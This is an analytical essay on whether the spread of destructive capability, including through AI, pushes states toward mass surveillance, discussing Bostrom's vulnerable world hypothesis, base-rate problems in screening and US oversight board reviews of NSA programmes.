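# How states respond when destructive capability spreads to individuals

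## What it means for destructive capability to spread, and what a state can do about it

Some technologies let one person or a small group do harm that once took an army or a state. Dynamite was one in the nineteenth century, and cheap drones and artificial intelligence (AI) are recent examples. In response, governments have variously restricted access to ingredients, guarded likely targets, punished offenders heavily, watched suspects, and sometimes watched everybody. History and political science can help answer whether AI, by putting dangerous abilities into more hands, will predictably push governments towards watching everybody.

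Attacks on electricity supply allow a comparison between states and individuals. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Serbia, American stealth fighters struck the electrical plant at Novi Sad and cut off power to 70 percent of the country, according to the U.S. Air Force's *1999 - Operation Allied Force*. By the end of its third week, the campaign had nearly 1,000 aircraft. In 2024 Skyler Philippi, a young man from Columbia, Tennessee, tried to black out part of Nashville with one drone. According to the Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon*, Philippi studied earlier attacks on substations, concluded that gunfire would not do enough, and decided to use a drone carrying explosives instead. FBI agents arrested him at the site, with the drone powered up and the explosive device beside it.

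Philippi's case is a limited example of destructive capability spreading to individuals. He threatened the power supply of thousands of homes, far fewer than most of a country. He had a plan, a target and an aircraft, but no explosive, and he ordered the plastic explosive from undercover FBI employees.

A more recent attack succeeded. According to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, a single hacker used two commercial AI systems to break into the agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, and one of the systems ran about 75 percent of the remote commands. The hacker took 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026). The attack's speed and breadth are new, since lone hackers had broken into government systems long before this. Brookings' *Democratizing harm* says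 that only a few years earlier, AI-enabled cyberattacks required a well-resourced state or a state-backed group.

### What spreads, and how fast

Destructive capability is the practical ability to kill, injure or disrupt on a scale that matters to a state. Diffusion is the spread of this capability from states and large organisations to small groups and individuals as it becomes cheaper or easier to use.

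The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, separates closed technological revolutions from open ones. Closed programmes produced nuclear weapons and jet fighters, which were expensive, rare and hard to build, and governments could keep count of who had them. Open revolutions are driven by commerce and tinkering, and users need not understand how the product works. Cronin says that closed weapons "proliferate", while open technologies "diffuse", as telegraphs and cars did. An Air University Press review of Cronin's book says a technology is useful to violent individuals when it is accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and no longer cutting-edge. AI fits the last trait badly, since companies sell the public access to some of the most advanced systems in existence.

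An attacker needs knowledge, materials, skill, a means of delivery, and enough concealment to complete the attack, and these seldom all spread at once.

Knowledge usually spreads fastest, and nobody can take it back once it has spread. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a warning like this persuades few people unless it gives reasons, and giving them passes on the dangerous idea.

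Materials spread only as fast as the factories and shops that supply them. War on the Rocks reports Cronin's finding that, of 1,291 reported bombings in the age of dynamite, the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. A newspaper could carry the recipe across an ocean, but the explosive had to come from nearby. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Bostrom credits this difficulty with much of the world's luck so far.

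Skill is harder to spread than either, at least in biology. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a thing and cannot easily write down. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried both chemistry and biology. He said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

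Researchers have since tested whether AI can supply that feel. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) put 153 novices into a real laboratory, some of them with access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Their tasks imitated parts of the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), access to the models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, although those with access got a little further through the intermediate steps. The review also cites a later analysis, according to which tests of this sort understate the risk because researchers have exaggerated how much tacit knowledge matters. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones were on sale by late 2026. The result is therefore good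 evidence that access to knowledge does not by itself give people practical skill, but weaker evidence about how large that gap will remain.

Some AI developers draw the same line when they measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using a tool. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether the company's model helped novices more than a rival model did in planning how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Nobody carried out the plans, so Reflection cautions that the trial did not measure laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, or whether the plans would have worked.

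Delivery and concealment get less attention, though plots often fail on them. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, had hundreds of millions of dollars and made sarin, a nerve agent. When the cult released it in the crowded Tokyo subway in March 1995, it killed 13 people. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the US military academy at West Point, draws the lesson that a group with money and scientific knowledge can still fall far short of a weapon of mass destruction. One cult is weak evidence for a general rule, but Aum had more money and scientific knowledge than almost any lone attacker could hope for.

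Philippi preferred to build his own drone to avoid detection by the police, but he talked to an informant about the effect of attacking substations and ordered explosives from undercover FBI employees. Whenever a plotter has to get something from another person, that person may report the plot. A machine that answers questions in private therefore not only increases the supply of knowledge but also removes a person who might have reported the plot, leaving only the company that runs the machine in a position to notice.

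### The range of responses

Because the components spread separately, a state can act on each one separately. It can try to hold back knowledge, license a material, or vet the people who acquire a skill. It can also leave the capability alone and act on its use and the harm that follows. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out five stages at which to intervene: a capability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on technology work at the first two stages. At the later stages, a state can make harmful use harder or less worthwhile, defend the target, or limit the damage.

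Seven kinds of response cover most of what governments do.

| Response | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing information | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of circulation | The United States ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in secret |
| Chokepoint control | Regulates a scarce material, device, supplier or service that a would-be attacker must pass through | Governments guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium |
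| Deterrence by punishment | Threatens penalties heavy enough to put people off | A US judge gave Brandon Russell 20 years for conspiring to destroy Baltimore's power grid |
| Hardening | Makes targets harder to damage or quicker to recover, without identifying attackers in advance | Grid operators keep backup equipment and plans for rapid repair |
| Targeted surveillance | Watches particular people or groups on specific suspicion | The FBI used informants and undercover employees against Philippi |
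| Mass surveillance | Collects or scans information about a whole population, or all users of a service, without individual suspicion | Chinese authorities track the Uighurs of Xinjiang through phones, checkpoints and biometric records |
| Violent repression | Kills, tortures or imprisons people whom it sees as a threat | Chinese authorities have reportedly detained over a million Muslims in Xinjiang, and cite violent extremism as a reason |

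In practice, states combine these approaches. The government first put Philippi under targeted surveillance, then threatened him with punishment of up to life in prison. Russell's co-conspirator in the Baltimore case was sentenced to 18 years, the Justice Department reported. Long sentences presumably work best at deterring people who expect to live to serve them, so they offer little protection against an attacker who is ready to die.

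The categories also overlap. A rule that makes shops record who buys a chemical is a chokepoint control, but the records are also a small piece of mass surveillance, since nearly everyone in them is a farmer or a hobbyist. Targeted surveillance differs from mass surveillance because it is based on suspicion, though both may use the same technology.

Unlike the other options, mass surveillance gives a government some hope of catching an attacker whose method it has not thought of. Chokepoint controls require the government to know which ingredient matters, and hardening requires it to guess the target. This difference explains much of surveillance's appeal, especially for a technology as general as AI. Bernardi and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI capabilities will become less workable as development gets cheaper, because governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers,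 perhaps one day including private citizens. They cite GPT-3, an early language model that cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020; two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They recommend that society adapt, with hardening as a prominent part of the effort, so the premise that restrictions will weaken does not by itself lead to surveillance. Cost and habit influence a government's choice among the seven options as much as logic does.

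### Whether surveillance is repression

Two of the seven responses, mass surveillance and violent repression, are forms of repression in the broad sense, which political scientists have measured for decades. Repression is a state's use or threat of coercion against people within its territory to make activity it sees as threatening harder or riskier. Researchers divide it into physical integrity violations, which are killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, and civil liberties restrictions, which are limits on speech, association, movement and privacy. Datasets most often measure physical integrity violations.

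Surveillance is hard to place in this scheme. In *State Repression and Political Order*, a review of the quantitative research, Davenport (2007) defines repression by the use or threat of physical sanctions, which seems to leave out a camera or a wiretap. Yet he lists surveillance and spying as examples, and argues for including covert and non-violent acts because governments choose from the whole range of methods. He excludes ordinary crime control, such as deterring violence and theft, but counts an investigation into someone's beliefs or associations as repression unless it is clearly connected with a possible breach of existing law.

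Of the cases above, the FBI's watch on Philippi falls outside the definition because it followed evidence of a planned crime. A programme that scans everybody's messages for bomb plots is harder to classify, because its purpose is crime control but it investigates millions of people with no connection to any offence. A government will naturally describe the programme by its purpose and critics by the number of people it investigates, and the definition does not settle which of them is right.

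According to Meduza (2023), the sociologist Jennifer Earl counts as repression anything that makes organising harder or constrains people's ability to act, and she includes private firms that sell surveillance tools. By that definition, surveillance is repressive as soon as it makes people hold back. Gaétan Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, instead models surveillance as a way for a government to gather information before deciding whether to repress. Even in that model, surveillance can frighten citizens before anyone is arrested, because they expect a better-informed government to repress more. Under some conditions it can also stir up dissent.

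Mass surveillance is most usefully classed as a civil liberties restriction, whatever its purpose, because it limits the privacy of people whom nobody suspects, and kept separate from violence. The separation matters because researchers have often built their datasets from newspapers, which Davenport notes pick up events above a certain level of significance. A massacre or a mass arrest is far more likely to be reported than a secret interception programme. A strong statistical finding about when governments kill or jail people may therefore be a poor guide to when they start to watch them.

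### From a spreading technology to a lasting law

The idea that AI will push states into watching everyone depends on a chain of causes. A destructive capability spreads, the government sees it as a threat and chooses a way to respond, and that response becomes law. Institutions such as courts, legislatures and elections can change what happens next at every step.

Any of the links can fail. Capability can spread without the government noticing, as Cronin worries it will with technologies that develop in commercial markets. Fear can also exceed capability, as when Aum's attack caused panic out of proportion to the cult's ability to kill. A government that perceives a threat correctly may still find that informants and existing criminal law are enough, as they were in Nashville. And a surveillance law may have a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A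 story can therefore be plausible at every step and still be a poor forecast. If four independent links each had a hypothetical 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41%.

States may also expand surveillance for reasons other than the spread of destructive capability. Surveillance has itself become cheaper, and a government that already wanted to watch its population can cite a spreading danger as the reason. The laws would look much the same in either case.

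All of this concerns the prediction that states will watch everyone, which is different from the claim that they should. Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology at some point makes devastation easy enough to cause, civilisation will need far stronger preventive policing or global governance to survive. This is strictly a conditional, though it is often read as making both claims. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and adds that its implications do not settle whether more surveillance would be desirable.

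A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might agree that a world of easily made weapons would need constant surveillance, yet expect governments to do it badly or to act only after several cities had been destroyed. It is also possible to expect governments to build the system because officials like having it, and to think it useless against the rare person who plans alone. What governments did about dynamite, encryption or drones is evidence for or against the prediction. The judgement also requires evidence on whether such a system would catch attackers and what it would do to everyone else, and a view of how much privacy a given amount of safety is worth.

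## The argument that spreading capability forces states to watch everyone

The best-known argument that survival requires universal surveillance starts from the observation that we are lucky plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to produce. In his 2019 thought experiment "easy nukes", Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

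Bostrom imagines that the American government hears of the discovery first and bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It has to close university departments without saying why. Some of the dismissed physicists and their students guess the reason, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently. The government can then try to restrict the ingredients, but no modern economy can do without metal, and pieces of old glass would lie around for a long time. Once bombs have destroyed several cities, Bostrom expects bans on glass and batteries, penalties as harsh as execution on the spot, paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. This is his optimistic version; in the pessimistic one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

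### From a thought experiment to a general claim

Glass and batteries do not make a bomb, so the story matters only if some future invention could make mass destruction that easy. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's people, and Bostrom describes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as insignificantly small by this standard.

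The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is. States cannot reliably stop a determined individual from doing something that nearly everybody condemns, which is why murder persists even in well-run countries. No institution can reliably solve the gravest coordination problems between states. People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

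The hypothesis covers several dangers, including weapons that tempt states to strike first. Bostrom calls the danger from individuals a Type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use to pose this danger. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might well survive. If the same five could instead make a germ in that year that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

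The argument for surveillance then runs as follows:

1. Continued invention may put mass destruction within reach of ordinary people.
2. In a large population, some of the people who can use such a technology will want to.
3. To survive, a society must then stop practically all of them before they act.
4. Only close monitoring of everyone can do that for every technology of this kind.

Bostrom reaches the last step, that states must watch everyone, by ruling out the alternatives. A halt to all invention would itself be a catastrophe, and slowing the riskiest research only delays the danger. Censorship fails because other people can rediscover what the censor hides. Controls on materials fail when the ingredients are already widely available, and threats of punishment don't deter people who accept their own destruction.

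Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. It could be one, hundreds or many thousands. Halving the residual helps only if that number falls between the residual's new size and its old one. A halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the number could fall anywhere in a range of three to six orders, each about equally likely, halving helps in 5 to 10 percent of cases.

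Any of the measures he rejects might be enough against a particular technology. Much of the argument depends on his demand for a single measure that would work against every technology.

Bostrom's candidate is the "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the feed and can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. Monitoring 330 million Americans would cost about $46 billion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price that isn't based on a cost estimate, but Bostrom expects cheaper cameras, storage and AI to make such a system affordable, and thinks savings from reducing ordinary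 crime could more than pay for it.

He stops short of recommending it, and says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he assumes they are well known. He mentions that despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that people who know they are being recorded may become timid and conventional. He leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

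### Drift and shock

Bostrom sketches two ways such a system could come about. A society could drift into near-total surveillance without ever deciding on it, as information gets easier to collect and analyse, people find the results convenient, and advertisers pay for them. Or it could become obvious that individuals have a way to cause mass destruction, and frightened governments could start a crash programme. He expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support even locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, so the number of false alarms would matter a great deal.

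Past cases can help show whether drift or shock is the main cause of growing surveillance. If it is drift, surveillance should grow as it gets cheaper, whether or not anyone attacks. If it is shock, surveillance should jump after attacks and scares.

Bostrom is unsure that states will respond to the danger. He points out that the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament despite decades under an acknowledged threat of nuclear annihilation. If a danger gives no unmistakable warning, the will to act may never appear. He therefore considers building surveillance systems in advance and keeping them on standby, though he concedes that this could make oppression more likely. He worries that states will do too little, too late, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that spreading capability forces them to watch everyone.

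### Wittes, Hammond and Amodei

In *Innovation's Darker Future*, the legal writer Wittes (2010) argued that once biotechnology lets individuals stock their own weapons of mass destruction, government will respond dramatically because it "will have no choice". In his opening scenario, set in 2025, a graduate student recreates smallpox, makes it deadlier, infects himself and mixes with as many people as he can. The government detains large numbers of infected people, classifies published research, requires gene-synthesis machines to report how they are used and asks scientists to inform on one another. It also starts a major surveillance effort against people with access to the equipment and the skill to use it, a group that is enormous but still far short of everyone.

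Wittes also notes that the United States treated two earlier technologies in opposite ways. The First Congress protected a right to own firearms, while later governments kept nuclear weapons entirely to themselves. The difference in destructive power explains much of this contrast, but the contrast still shows that states can respond to a dangerous technology in more than one way. Wittes doubts that repressive measures would do much good and expects companies and universities to share responsibility for security.

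Five years later Wittes and Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, asked in *The Future of Violence* how anyone can govern a world in which "anyone can attack anyone from anywhere". The liberal state rests on a bargain in which people give up some liberty to a government that can protect them, and Wittes and Blum ask what remains of that bargain when the government can no longer protect them. According to American University's *Book Review*, they want more surveillance powers for the state, mandatory safety features in dangerous products, and liability for software makers. They deny that these measures must reduce liberty overall, and compare them to the patrols that made Roman roads safe to travel. Cameron Pringle's review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* points out that people who come to fear their fellow citizens more than their government may tolerate a more powerful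 police. On this account, the pressure for surveillance comes from the public as much as from officials.

In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond argues that spreading capability could lead to mass surveillance even without a catastrophic weapon. He imagines that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society could change its norms to accept nakedness, adapt physically with lead underwear and impenetrable walls, or ban the glasses and create an agency to inspect everybody's eyewear. Voluntary restraint would not last, because each person gains by using the glasses whatever the others do. The glasses stand for AI, which can already detect people in a room from the way they disturb a Wi-Fi signal.

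Hammond expects a mixture of all three. He says that after September 2001 Americans fortified their airports, expanded surveillance and got used to both, and that in retrospect they overreacted. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused 1,600 extra road deaths the next year. Yet a tiny minority can change the rules for everyone, as when shared spaces ban peanuts because a few people are allergic. So he thinks more places may come to work like airports, where people must give up some privacy to enter. This surveillance could spread building by building, without a national programme. Hammond hopes defensive uses of AI will make adaptation the easier option, because he thinks liberal democracy could give way to either an all-seeing state or a collapsing one.

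Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears both attacks by individuals and surveillance by states. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that mass destruction requires motive and ability, which are rarely found in the same person. Someone able to release a plague is probably a disciplined expert with a promising career to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill lacks the skill. If AI gives the loner a virologist's skill, that protection disappears.

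Amodei accepts most of what Bostrom assumes about individuals but rejects mass surveillance as the remedy. He worries more about powerful actors who use AI to seize or keep power, and he calls domestic mass surveillance with AI a bright red line. He also warns that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. He instead favours safeguards inside AI models, laws that make developers disclose their risks, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and better defences against disease. Anthropic sells AI models, so he has a commercial reason to prefer these measures to heavier controls, although he adds that AI companies need close watching too.

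### The arithmetic

A simple formula shows why the worry grows as capability spreads:

Expected successful attacks per year = population × share willing × share able × chance of success

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. At exactly one in a million, a country of 330 million people has 330 of them. If 0.1 percent of the population is able to carry out an attack, and each person who is both willing and able makes one attempt a year, the country can expect 0.33 attempts a year, or about one every three years. If 10 percent is able, it can expect 33 a year.

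Now suppose that every attempt succeeds unless the authorities intercept it, and that the country will tolerate one success a century, or 0.01 a year. With 0.33 attempts a year, the authorities must stop 97 percent of them. With 33, they must stop 99.97 percent. They could once afford to miss one plot in 33, and can now afford to miss one in 3,300. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Willing | Able | Attempts that would work if not intercepted | Attempts a year | Interception needed |
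|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | All | 0.33 | 97% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | All | 33 | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | All | 3.3 | 99.7% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1 in 100 | 33 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 2 in a million | 10% | All | 66 | 99.985% |

The formula assumes that willing people are as likely to be able as everyone else. If Amodei is right that ability and motive tend to exclude each other, the increase is larger than the formula suggests. For example, if willing people were only a tenth as likely as others to be able before the technology spread, the country's expected number of attempts would have been 0.033 a year, and the rise to 33 would be a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold.

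It also counts every attack equally, whatever its size. In Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019), Phil Torres quotes a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people program ten million tiny explosive drones and release them on New York from trucks. If one in ten drones killed someone, a million people would die. One such attack a century would average 10,000 deaths a year, so a country might well want a stricter limit.

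### Objections and replies

All of these results depend on how many people are willing, and Bostrom's one in a million is a guess. In 2010, Wittes found it puzzling that a catastrophic biological attack had not yet happened. One explanation, which Amodei takes seriously, is that few people want to commit one and most of those would bungle it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, cannot easily single out victims, offers little to people with military fantasies, and takes months of patience that most disturbed individuals lack. Amodei would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he calls this flimsy protection, because motives change, organised terrorists do have patience, and the attack only has to happen once. Bostrom adds that a first attack would give other people the idea.

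The table shows how much this disagreement matters. If the willing are ten times rarer than Bostrom supposes and only one attempt in a hundred would work, intercepting 70 percent is enough, and the case for watching everyone looks much weaker. Torres, who thinks a panopticon might be better than one catastrophe after another, accepts that defensive technology may outpace offensive technology, which would further lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. Nobody can measure how common the willing are, or how often their attempts would work, for a technology that does not exist yet.

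Surveillance may also add to the threat it is meant to contain. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to hate the world, so creeping surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual and seem to justify still more surveillance. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković illustrates it with fiction and offers no data.

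Even if Ćirković is right, the size of the effect matters. By Bostrom's reasoning about orders of magnitude, doubling the residual would add only a little risk, about as much as halving it would remove. In the simpler arithmetic above, doubling the residual doubles the number of attempts, so a surveillance system that had this effect would need to stop more than half of all attempts to do any good. A nearly perfect system could still reduce the number of successful attacks, but one that missed many attempts might increase it. Ćirković accepts that in an unlucky world something like the panopticon could be necessary.

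A harder problem is that governments have killed far more people than lone attackers have, and they could use a system that can find any plotter to find any dissident too. Amodei points out that autocrats have so far needed many people to carry out their orders, some of whom refuse, and that AI could remove this limit. Bostrom considers in a footnote whether rulers with AI police and robot workers might kill much of their own population. He replies that they would have less reason to, since the police would keep them in power anyway and automation would make everyone cheap to support. His reply may ease the worry about mass killing, but it doesn't ease the worry about permanent tyranny.

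Bostrom also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, and argues that building a careful scheme in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He admits that how likely this is to work in practice needs further study. Even a small risk of abuse matters. In a country that tolerates a 1 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, a surveillance system that brought a 1 percent yearly chance of an equally deadly abuse would double the danger.

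The last objection is that actual technologies may have chokepoints. Bostrom designed "easy nukes" to have none. If vaccines or controls on a scarce supply could contain a technology, it would not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. The step from a Type-1 vulnerability to extraordinary policing is therefore close to true by definition, and the dispute is over whether any actual technology will fit the description. Plutonium does not fit it, and biology may not either. Bostrom himself proposes that a few closely monitored firms should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Ćirković would go further and map possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone builds them.

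Even an imperfect chokepoint can lower the share of plots that the authorities must catch. If it stops 99 percent of 33 attempts, an average of 0.33 remain, and the authorities are back to needing to catch 97 percent. Together the two layers stop 99.97 percent of attempts, provided that the plots that get past the chokepoint are no harder for the authorities to catch than the rest.

Bostrom replies that such measures protect against only some technologies, and perhaps only for a time. They also work only where they are in place. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, and when he wrote, no federal rule required suppliers to screen orders. AI companies can also block dangerous answers, but the filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and Amodei worries that competitors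 will drop theirs to save money. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to run gives up most of this control. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond values open models as a check on monopoly by the state or a few large companies, but warns that if they spread offensive abilities faster than defences can adapt, they could hasten the surveillance state that their supporters most fear.

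## Whether mass surveillance can find the few who would attack

In his case for universal monitoring, Bostrom assumes that a government watching everyone can recognise the few people planning an attack. This is difficult even with a very accurate test, because almost everyone tested is innocent.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a government screens 330 million people, of whom 330 would carry out an attack. Its test flags 99 percent of the attackers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag about 327 attackers and 330,000 innocent people, so about one alert in a thousand identifies an attacker.

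The base rate, or share of attackers in the population, is one in a million. The test flags 99 percent of attackers and 0.1 percent of innocent people, so an attacker is 990 times as likely to be flagged. An alert therefore raises the chance that someone is an attacker from one in a million to about 990 in a million, which means the flagged person is still almost certainly innocent.

The problem remains even when attackers are much more common. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, a campaign group's critique of airline passenger screening, gives the example of a population of one million that includes 100 terrorists, which is a hundred times Bostrom's rate. A test that is right 99 percent of the time would flag 99 of the terrorists and 9,999 other people.

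Banks also get false alarms when they look for stolen credit cards. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security technologist Schneier (2006) pointed out that customers hardly mind these, since each takes only a few minutes on the phone. Terrorist plots are much rarer than card fraud and fit no well-defined profile, so he concluded that false alarms would make even a very accurate system useless. In 2008 the US National Research Council called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable", according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Anti-Terrorist Data Mining Doesn't Work Very Well*.

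Mass surveillance may still have some use if an attack could destroy a city, since a government might then be willing to check a thousand people to find one attacker. The government can also reduce false alarms. The accuracy figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the surveillance system's design.

| Design | Attackers flagged | Attackers missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker flagged |
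|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test of everyone | 327 | 3 | 330,000 | 1,010 |
| A second test, equally accurate, with unrelated mistakes | 323 | 7 | 330 | 1 |
| A second test that repeats half of the first test's false alarms | 323 | 7 | 165,000 | 510 |
| AI review that clears 99% of false alerts and keeps 95% of true ones | 310 | 20 | 3,300 | 11 |
| One test, only of people who order a dangerous material | 163 | 167 | 33 | 0.2 |

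A second test works very well if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, but in practice they are often related. For example, both tests may flag a novelist for reading about explosives.

The last row assumes that 33,000 people a year order the material, including half of the attackers. One buyer in 200 is then an attacker, so the same test produces mostly true alerts. A chokepoint makes surveillance far more accurate for the people who have to pass through it, but the government still misses attackers who find another method.

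Cheap AI review is less important if the government screens people only once a year, because about 180 full-time analysts could read all 330,000 files at an hour each. If the test flagged a different 0.1 percent of the population every week, there would be 17 million alerts a year, and only AI could review them affordably. Even then, AI can clear someone only if the file contains evidence of innocence. Otherwise, an investigator has to gather more evidence.

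Each extra stage also misses some real attackers. A country facing 33 attempts a year would have to stop 99.97 percent of them, and none of these designs comes close. Missing 1 percent would let through about one attack every three years.

Bostrom's camera system would have an advantage over a test of this kind because it would record what people do, and although many innocent people talk about bombs, very few assemble one. But it would also have to make far more judgements. If it judged each person once in each of 16 waking hours, it would make 5.3 billion judgements a day. Keeping false alarms below 1,000 a day would allow only about one per five million judgements.

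### What the US oversight board found

Some of the best public evidence on real programmes comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US agency that can examine classified material. PCLOB (2014) reviewed a programme, begun after the September 2001 attacks, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Once an official had a reasonable suspicion that a number was connected with terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If every number had 100 contacts, those three steps could reach about a million numbers.

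Intelligence agencies gave PCLOB 12 cases in which they said the records had contributed to a success. The board studied classified files on each case, questioned officials, and asked whether ordinary requests for particular people's records would have worked as well. In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, and in five they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In four urgent investigations they supplied numbers quickly but did not help stop an attack. Some cases fell into more than one group. The records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect in only one case, and that person had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation but was not planning an attack. PCLOB knew of no case in which the programme had directly contributed to discovering or disrupting a plot.

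Officials had often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was already monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to ask how to mix explosives. The FBI used a targeted demand for records to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, then followed him from Colorado to New York. Zazi abandoned the plot when he learned that the authorities were watching him. The bulk phone records supplied a previously unknown number for one accomplice, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice.

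A narrower programme, which left the bulk records with the phone companies, did little better. In 2020 PCLOB found that it had led to only 15 intelligence reports and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. Changes in communications technology were part of the reason.

The email monitoring that exposed Zazi was done under Section 702, a law that lets the government collect the messages of chosen foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans. In a second 2014 review, PCLOB examined individual cases, most of them from the same government list of successes, and judged this programme much more favourably. In about 30 cases Section 702 had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and in about 20 it had helped an existing investigation. A rough count found well over 100 arrests. According to Lawfare, all five board members agreed in 2023 that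 the programme's intelligence was valuable enough for Congress to renew it, though they disagreed about how to reform it.

PCLOB attributed the difference mainly to targeting. Section 702 surveillance starts with a particular person the government already knows something about, and attackers are far more common among an al-Qaeda courier's correspondents than among the public. But the programmes also differed in what they collected. Zazi asked about explosives in his email, while a phone record would have shown only that he had contacted someone. The comparison therefore can't show how much of Section 702's success came from targeting and how much from reading the messages.

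Neither programme searched the whole population's messages for signs of a plot. Even searches of the bulk call records began with a suspicious phone number. PCLOB's reviews are good evidence that storing everyone's call records added little to targeted methods, but the reviews did not cover a nationwide AI search of what people write.

The newest evidence is weaker. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes a 2023 case in which the FBI searched the Section 702 data for an American who had researched specific infrastructure sites to attack, and stopped him less than a month after first identifying him. This example, like many others in the report, comes from the agencies that use the programme. PCLOB's staff wrote the report when the board had only one member and could not vote on it. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs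 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) links this to concerns about independence. Targeted surveillance can also grow very large. The number of people targeted under Section 702 rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to about 350,000 in 2025.

### How lone attackers come to light

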